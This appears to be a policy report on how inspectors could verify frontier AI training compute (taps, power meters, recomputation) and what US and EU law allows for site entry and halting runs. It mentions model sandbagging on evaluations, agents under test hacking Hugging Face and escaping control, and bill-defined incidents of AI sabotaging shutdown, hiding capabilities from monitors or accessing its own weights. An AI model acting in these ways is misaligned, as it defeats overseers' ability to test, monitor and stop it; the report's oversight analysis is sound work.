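Network taps would collect some of the information inspectors need. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Operators could add such devices to existing chips, though the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway at the boundary of the data center that would record the time and a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, so it can be used to check the data without revealing the content. If inspectors later asked, the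 operator would have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a company log every input and output of a served model, along with the model version and random seed, and that an isolated server rerun a random sample. The proposal is meant to catch someone smuggling weights out, but inspectors could use the same logs to check which model a site was serving. If 1 percent of the entries were false, rerunning 500 random entries would catch at least one false entry more than 99 percent of the time. However, sampling the logs would not detect jobs that were never logged.

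Rerunning a job works as proof only if an honest rerun gives the same answer. AI chips round heavily, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, so two honest runs can differ slightly. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traced the causes of these differences and concluded that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software to the last bit, provided the verifier knows certain details of the software and hardware. When the verifier has those details, the operator can't blame a mismatch in inference on noise.

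Scher and Thiergart call the combination of these checks compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors rerun some of the recorded work to confirm it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. Over 30 days, Harrow Flats has 72 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can account for 68 million, the remaining 4 million could yield at most about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a seventh of a 10²⁶ limit. If the same number went unaccounted for every month, the total could exceed the limit in seven months, so inspectors have to keep a running total.

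The weakness is that a genuine job might have taken less machine time than the operator claims, leaving room for something else. A power meter offers a check on the total, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how good a check it is. Put simply, the energy budget allows:

Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

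Available machine time sets a second limit, and the smaller of the two limits applies. The uncertainties are large because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

The measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave a worst-case bound on hidden computation of 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the meter alone could rule out almost nothing. That bound is deliberately cautious, but one working schedule did hide at least 0.41 of capacity. When inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059.

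In a cluster that does 10²⁰ operations a second, a hidden 41 percent of capacity would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 28 days. A hidden 5.9 percent would take more than six months. Both calculations assume that the declared work took place. Inspectors cannot confirm this with a power meter, so metering is useful alongside recomputation but a poor substitute for it.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

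So far, "training" has meant something inspectors could at least define. When most training was text prediction, a run was one very large job that looked quite different from serving users, so Heim and colleagues could reasonably expect operators to tell the two apart.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, because a model does inference when it attempts a task. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier measurements in which generating the attempts took from roughly 70 percent to over 90 percent of the time in each training step. In the paper's own smaller test, generation took 49 percent of the time, and 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length.

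This stage also uses the same inference software that companies use to serve customers. Gholipour and colleagues stress that it differs from ordinary serving because the slowest attempts hold up the whole cycle and training requires the exact probability the model gave to each piece of text. An inspector with access to the logs might also see that the model answers the same question many times and that none of the answers go to customers. Power measurements would reveal little of this, because it concerns the content and purpose of the work.

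The two stages increasingly run on different machines as well. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a trend toward systems that generate attempts and update weights in parallel on separate hardware, with the trainer using attempts from slightly older versions of the model. In the setup described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, a small group of machines holds and updates the weights, a larger group produces the attempts, and the scoring can run on another cluster.

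A site-wide power meter may have trouble detecting this kind of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a suspect run that used 90 percent of the AI workload's power, and they say they did not test training without a synchronized rhythm. In a cluster like Mellum2's, the machines that update weights might use only a small part of the site's power, while the other machines would be doing something very close to inference. A network tap might work better, because the trainer has to keep sending new weights to the machines that generate attempts, which ordinary serving does not require.

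Counting the compute becomes harder too. Rahman and Tajdari note that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it, because working out the corrections takes twice as much as making the prediction. If a system generates some text and then trains on all of it once, the training update accounts for about three-quarters of the operations. But generation can take most of the time, because producing text piece by piece leaves chips idle while data arrives from memory. A rule that counts only the update would cover most of this system's operations but perhaps a small share of its chip-hours. If the system discards many of its attempts, as some do, the update's share of the operations falls as well.

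Even perfect knowledge of a computation would not always show whether it was serving customers or the first stage of training, because that can depend on what the company does later. For example, a company could save the answers it gives customers today and train on them next month. Regulators could count all generation whose output is used to update a model's weights as part of the training run. That seems sensible, but inspectors would then have to track data from one job to another as well as monitor the chips.

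### How close the instruments are to working

The three most detailed studies of AI verification are fairly optimistic, on conditions that matter a good deal.

Baker and colleagues based their paper on published work and 18 expert interviews. They consider rules on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and assume that states are determined to hide violations. They describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, national intelligence, whistleblowers, and interviews. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built, but that operators will probably be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers are also not fully independent. The network taps and the sensors both need small trusted computing clusters to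 analyze their data, so if nobody builds those clusters, both layers would work less well.

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are strongly committed to cooperation and that the cheaters are well-resourced states. They judge that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research before they can be used. They still think verifying many agreements is feasible, even very soon, because more access, such as letting inspectors enter the building and read the code, can often replace missing technology.

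*Verification for International AI Governance*, led by Ben Harack at Oxford, is the most encouraging of the three. Its scheme requires new verification hardware in data centers, plus a jointly verified facility that can run private computations. The paper estimates that this would take a few years of serious effort, based on pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute a given capability requires, and that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work, which treaties may also have to cover.

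The Oxford report also grades types of agreement. It gives a "No" to whether states could verify rules on data-center computation today, and a "Yes" to whether they could after five years of serious effort. Detecting and responding to an emergency in a data center gets a "No" today and only a "Maybe" after five years. The argument from known sites often rests on the idea of an emergency stop, so this uncertainty deserves more attention than the headline finding gets.

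The 2026 experiments are real progress because they replaced speculation about power signals with measurements, but they do not yet look like the serious effort described in these studies. Each physical test used only one chip. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training across many chips with an external meter, but say the equipment is not currently available. Frontier developers own hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, so the obstacle seems to be access and money more than physics. A government that borrowed one hall of a data center could probably find out quickly whether these instruments work.

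### A large run and a dangerous model

If the instruments work, inspectors can establish that a developer's training run passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they still won't know what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy" for risk. Baker and colleagues say that proving compliance with a technical rule leaves open whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it.

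The size of a training run can overstate or understate how dangerous the resulting model is. A very large run may produce a model no more dangerous than those already on sale. A smaller run may produce a dangerous one if algorithms have improved since the threshold was set, or if the developer started from a capable existing model and added reinforcement learning.

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing whether a model is dangerous. The tester must have the right model and not a weaker substitute. The test must not leak the developer's secrets or the tester's questions. The test must also measure the danger. For the first two, they suggest running the model inside a protected area of the chip that allows only code both sides have approved, then checking that the weights match those the developer trained or deployed. They expect basic versions of this soon, though existing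 chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

The third difficulty is evaluating the models themselves, which better chips will not solve. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test, among the open problems. Inspectors cannot yet avoid this problem by looking directly inside the model, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party.

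Inspectors can add up the compute used while a training run is still under way, but they can't test the final model until the run ends. They could test checkpoints earlier, but a test that finds no problems would apply only to that checkpoint, and the developer may be planning another two months of training.

### Trade secrets and weights

Companies and governments have good reason to dislike these inspections. Someone who can read a developer's code can learn how it trains its models, and anyone who leaves with a copy of the weights has the model itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some agreements.

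Even a probe that never touches the code can reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier research that used physical signals from computing hardware to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even text that users had typed. A probe that lets an inspector detect whether a chip is training could therefore be useful to a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, which suggests that inspectors could partly address this risk by using a much slower probe that gives away less.

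Other safeguards are meant to let inspectors learn an answer without seeing the material behind it. With confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, the developer supplies its model, the inspectors supply their test, and both sides approve the program that combines them. Each side sees the result but not what the other supplied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this already works for some forms of verification but is unlikely to be secure against every attack a state could mount.

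The most common proposal for rerunning declared work is a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. It would hold the weights, data and code long enough to check them, and release only the verdict. This should reassure a developer that fears the inspectors, though keeping several rivals' most valuable secrets in one building may worry a developer that fears theft.

Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to very large uses of compute, so that it never applies to smaller companies and researchers. They worry that overseers might misuse their power. Some verification devices could also switch chips off, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

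These safeguards are weakest in the short term. Scher and Thiergart advise making up for missing technology with more access, so under their approach the earliest inspections would also be the most intrusive. Chip counts and cameras reveal fairly little to a rival, but they cannot show what kind of run is under way. A government that wanted to recompute part of a frontier run this year would have to persuade the developer to hand over its weights, data and code, and the neutral facility meant to receive them does not exist.

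## Legal power to enter and monitor a site

Most of the instruments in the last section need someone at the site to install or operate them. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law that lets officials enter a data center to watch a company train a model. Existing laws mostly give access to documents, and some allow tests of models.

These rights differ in how much they let officials learn. A right to documents lets them demand a developer's safety plans or its records of the compute a run used. A right to test a model lets them question it or examine its code, wherever the machines are. With a right of entry, they could go into Harrow Flats, the invented campus, count the chips, clamp a probe to a power cable and compare what they find with the developer's records. A developer could falsify a document or submit a weaker model for testing,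 and entry would help officials detect either.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that even a routine safety inspection is a search and normally needs a warrant if the occupant refuses. It applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse in *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day.

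Inspectors can get an administrative warrant more easily than detectives can get a criminal one. They only have to show that the inspection follows reasonable standards, such as the time since the last visit, and don't need grounds to suspect the particular building. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal workplace-safety inspector needed a warrant to search an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm. It also said that a judge could issue one under a neutral enforcement plan, without telling the owner beforehand.

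Congress could therefore send inspectors to every campus above 100 megawatts once a year, and the need for warrants would be only a modest obstacle. The lack of a statute is a bigger obstacle, because a judge cannot approve an inspection program that no legislature has created. *Camara* also did not rule out entry without a warrant in an emergency, but an emergency exception would hardly justify months of routine monitoring.

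In a few industries, inspectors can skip the warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. The owner had neither a license nor the required record of vehicles, so they checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because the business was "closely regulated", and set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
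- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) showed how narrow this exception is. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and officers could arrest an operator who refused. The Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Cities had long licensed hotels, but the Court found that running one did not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public.

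Under *Patel*, an agency can also lawfully subpoena documents without first asking a judge, as long as the company can challenge the demand before facing a penalty.

### Whether AI training is closely regulated

A court applying *Patel* in late 2026 would probably say no. Federal review of new models before release is voluntary under a June 2026 executive order, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). As of that month, Congress had not formally authorized the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A developer could reasonably argue that it had no notice to expect inspectors.

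AI's short history of regulation would not necessarily rule out inspections without warrants. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld such inspections of mines, the Court said that judging an industry only by how long it had been regulated would produce absurd results, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. The government would argue that frontier training can produce a model that helps people make weapons. A developer would reply that most runs produce ordinary commercial products and that any danger comes later, from how people use the model.

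Congress could strengthen the government's case by regulating the industry more heavily. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modeled on the oversight of national banks, with federal approval of high-risk systems before release. A chartered company would know from the start that it was under supervision. The proposal is a framework that she has not introduced as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

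*Burger*'s second condition might still be hard to meet. A judge can issue a warrant without alerting the owner, so the government would have to explain why seeking one would defeat the inspection. Inspectors who want to count chips have time to get a warrant, because an operator can't remove 100,000 of them in an afternoon. The exception is easier to justify for unannounced checks of running work, since an engineer can stop a suspicious job in seconds.

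### Sensors, pictures and other people's records

Some instruments would have to stay at the site between visits. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring electronic devices in trucks to record driving hours, treating trucking as a closely regulated industry. In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry GPS trackers that ran around the clock. It ruled on statutory and administrative grounds but also raised serious Fourth Amendment concerns. A permanent power sensor in a data center would raise the same dispute, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether courts considered AI training closely regulated.

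Officials have much more freedom to observe a site from outside the fence. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a second visit to a Michigan plant, so the agency hired an aerial photographer. The Court held that the photography was not a search. It suggested that using technology unavailable to the public, such as satellites, might require a warrant, but anyone can now buy satellite pictures. Thermal imaging carries somewhat more legal risk, because in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) the Court held that pointing a thermal imager at a house was a search. That decision rested on the privacy of the home, which doesn't extend to data centers.

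Officials could also seek a tenant's records from the operator, much as Heim and colleagues proposed. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records. A developer that rents machines might similarly be unable to object if a statute required the operator to hand over billing data, although the operator could object. The Court has since given more protection to some records that other companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which Lau and colleagues also cover, it ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that police had conducted a search when they compelled Google to give them phone location data. A company's lawyers would cite the case, although its computing logs reveal much less about anyone's private life than location data does.

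### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the best American precedent for basing inspectors at a site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began basing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has usually assigned at least two inspectors to each site and limited how long they stay, so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff.

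Under the NRC's rule as of 2025, a plant must give these inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access" like that of regular employees, subject to security and radiation controls. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC can insist on this because nobody may run a commercial reactor without a federal license, and inspection is one of the license's conditions. An AI developer needs no license to start a training run. A license also helps the government defend inspections against property claims. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto it for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court treated reasonable health and safety inspections differently when they are a condition of a permit or license. A law that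 put private verifiers on a campus without any such permit would expose the government to a claim for compensation.

The comparison with nuclear plants works less well inside the building. A nuclear inspector can check pumps and read gauges in the control room, but an inspector at Harrow Flats would see rows of nearly identical servers, and the engineers who control the training run may work in another city. An AI resident inspector would therefore need access to the developer's systems and staff as well as the server halls. At a rented site, the law would have to bind both the operator and the developer.

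Two inspectors at each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would be only 198 people, but it might be hard to find that many who understand frontier training and would accept a government salary.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

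Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. For models with systemic risk, developers must keep records that include the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access through an API, the connection that software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

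This is a right to test a model, and its wording could cover the model's internals, but neither article mentions entering premises. The Commission can enter premises in antitrust cases and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, so European lawmakers had precedents for granting that power.

EU product-safety law may give the European Commission's AI Office another way to enter a site. The AI Act as adopted gives the office the powers of a product-safety authority over an AI system whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. EU product law lets such authorities enter business premises to look for violations. But these powers apply to the finished product and wouldn't clearly cover the training of its successor. The Commission also can't send inspectors to the United States without American consent, and the five largest sites in Epoch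 AI's database are all there.

The AI Act covers little of what happens during training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may come before the run ends. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore know about a run in progress but have to wait until the model is released in Europe to test it. A company that kept the model for purely internal use could largely avoid the Commission's scrutiny.

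### State laws on verifiers and auditors

American states have started to regulate the people who check AI companies. Random Lengths News describes two recent California laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

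A registry helps a company find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't require the company to let that auditor into a data center. Governor Gavin Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, which suggests that California's existing laws don't already require this.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, but a developer could start and finish a training run of a few months between two audits. The auditor would then learn about the run from records and staff, after the weights existed.

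### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give outsiders more access to American developers than these state laws appear to. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and applies to developers that have started or finished such a run.

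A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to retain a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

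The verifier would assess risks, including those from models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. The Commerce official in charge could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the developer to give the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems that the verifier reasonably needs. "Systems" could well include the computers running a training job. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could seek a court order. But the bill does not provide for verifiers embedded at the company or give officials a right to enter a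 building. A developer could require the annual auditor to review material on the company's premises, but only to protect confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

The bill also focuses on companies more than sites. Developers would register their main place of business and every US office, but not the data centers where they train. The access provision places the duty on the developer and does not mention a separate operator. A verifier checking Anthropic could ask Anthropic for logs of its work at Colossus 1, but might need SpaceX's permission to enter the data halls.

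Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that a different bill, H.R. 9183, would cover AI data centers above 50 megawatts, including connected groups of facilities, and require annual environmental reports to the EPA. The reports might help officials identify and measure sites, but would not give them access to training runs.

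Using private verifiers would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge than the Los Angeles hotel ordinance because the Attorney General would have to go to court to collect a penalty. A developer could still object that fines might build up by $1 million a day while it argued its case.

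The bill's treatment of state law is changing, but the July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That expressly includes any requirement to give auditors access to weights, training data or source code. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Laws that don't single out AI developers, such as those that let fire inspectors visit a site, would survive.

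On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve more protective state laws and make the federal rules a minimum. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These audits would bring the bill's oversight closer to the training process, but none of the reported changes would station a verifier at a data center.

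Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier-safety laws, but says the timing is uncertain under a Republican president.

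After enactment, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier. They could therefore go about 18 months without one even if the department met its deadline and issued a license immediately.

The table covers the main instruments, including bills that Congress had not passed by early December 2026. It omits the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill on shutdowns.

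| Instrument | Trigger | Who enters or gets access | Training, or only released models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administrative warrant | A statute creating inspections, and an occupant's refusal | Government inspectors | Could reach training, but no federal statute creates such inspections |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | A need for information, doubts about compliance, or systemic risk | The Commission or its experts, through documents and technical access | Mainly models on the EU market |
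| California SB 813 | An assessment of an AI system or model | An independent verification organization | No evident right to observe training |
| California AB 1405 | An audit of compliance with state law | Nobody; it registers auditors and sets their standards | No evident right to observe training |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit, from 2028 | An auditor | Possibly training, but after the fact |
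| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Large developer, model above 10²⁶ operations | A private auditor, with access to records, staff and systems | Both, so far as the developer's own framework covers them |
| FRONTIER Act verification (bill) | Very large developer, model above 10²⁶ operations | A licensed private verifier, with access on request | Both, including internal use, but with no embedded observer |
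| H.R. 9183 (bill) | AI data center above 50 megawatts | Nobody; the operator sends reports to the EPA | Covers training sites, but only their environmental effects |
| NRC resident inspection (comparison) | A federal license to run a reactor | Government inspectors based at the plant | Not an AI power; covers the plant while it operates |

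## Legal power to order a halt

Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run can only report it unless some official has the legal power to stop it. The US government came closest to using such a power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company withdrew both worldwide, and they stayed offline until Commerce lifted the restriction 18 days later. But the order applied to a service Anthropic was selling, not to a data center or a training run.

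### The June 2026 export-control order

Governments use export controls to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign buyers. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to technology inside the country can also count as an export. Companies normally learn what needs a license from a public list. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a license requirement on a particular product by sending a single company an "is informed" letter.

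Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June, shortly after the company released the two models. Reuters obtained a copy. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the letter's rationale was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed an individual license before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. The letter invoked a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies.

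Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but a company that sells access over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that the models no longer needed a license (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

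The criticism was mostly about procedure. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence pointed to military-intelligence use, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would get the order lifted.

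Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but this one relied on a section of the statute that does contain an interagency review process. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official explained the controls by saying that Anthropic had been unwilling to address vulnerabilities in Fable 5 and that the government had lost trust in the company.

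XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The export-control system offers little of that. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court.

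The June order shows that Washington can get a model withdrawn quickly when the company complies. It is much weaker evidence that Washington could stop a training run. An American developer that trains a model in Tennessee with American staff exports nothing. An export order might still slow the run if many of the engineers were foreign nationals, since giving them access to the model could count as an export, or if the developer wanted to move checkpoints abroad. Those effects would depend on the company's staffing and logistics and have little to do with how dangerous the run was.

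### Other powers the government already has

President Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities provide adequate tools for regulating and prosecuting technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The main candidates for stopping a training run are emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and the courts.

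The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions and freeze property, often within hours. But the threat behind the emergency must come largely from outside the United States, and the property or transaction must involve a foreign interest. These conditions are easier to meet for a Chinese company renting American chips than for an American developer's own training run, although the government might cite the developer's foreign investors as the foreign interest. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the Act to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models.

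The Act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that the exemption also covers a model's outputs, and perhaps its weights. That argument seems weaker against an order to stop a computation before the model exists.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers for the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. A president could conceivably claim a developer's chips for defense work, which would displace a training run. However, Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, so an order to leave 100,000 chips idle would be an odd use of it, and a court might well reject the order.

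A president without a suitable statute could try to seize the site. President Truman did this with the steel mills in 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Under Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, now the standard guide to such cases, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. In Truman's case, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes. A developer's lawyers would make a similar argument about the shutdown bills that Congress has so far not passed, although failing to pass a bill is weaker evidence of Congress's will than voting it down.

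A judge can also issue a temporary order the day the government asks for it, but the government needs a legal claim to bring. In 1971 it failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and several justices stressed that Congress had not authorized such an injunction. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed that injunction. No federal statute expressly allows injunctions against AI training.

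On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents, under test, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the complaint is about how OpenAI develops and tests its models, an injunction could in principle apply before any release, which the June export order didn't attempt.

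The case also shows how slow this route can be. The state opened its investigation in September, about two months after the attack, and sued two months after that. A developer could finish a training run in those four months. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

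### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Under the text that Lieu posted, the Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise the shutdown power through the federal cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices for cloud rental. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak, that sum buys about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Harrow Flats, the invented campus with 100,000 H100s, would perform that many in 17 days. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million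 in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything would therefore be exempt unless the department changed the definitions, which it must review every year.

Four kinds of event, which the bill calls covered incidents, could lead to an order:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
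- The system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The Secretary would have to determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these events had already occurred. A strong suspicion that one was coming would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate. The bill's measures range from slowing the system's output to shutting it down, and include cutting its computing allocation, disabling a single capability and suspending the system. The department would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether customers could move to a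 backup or an earlier version.

Nearly all of the bill's requirements for halting a system concern models already in use. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down, but the bill never mentions stopping a training run. The power to "shut down" a system might cover training. More likely, a company could comply by turning off the model it was serving while continuing to train its successor. It would have to preserve the weights of the model it shut down, which would help investigators but also leave the model ready to restart.

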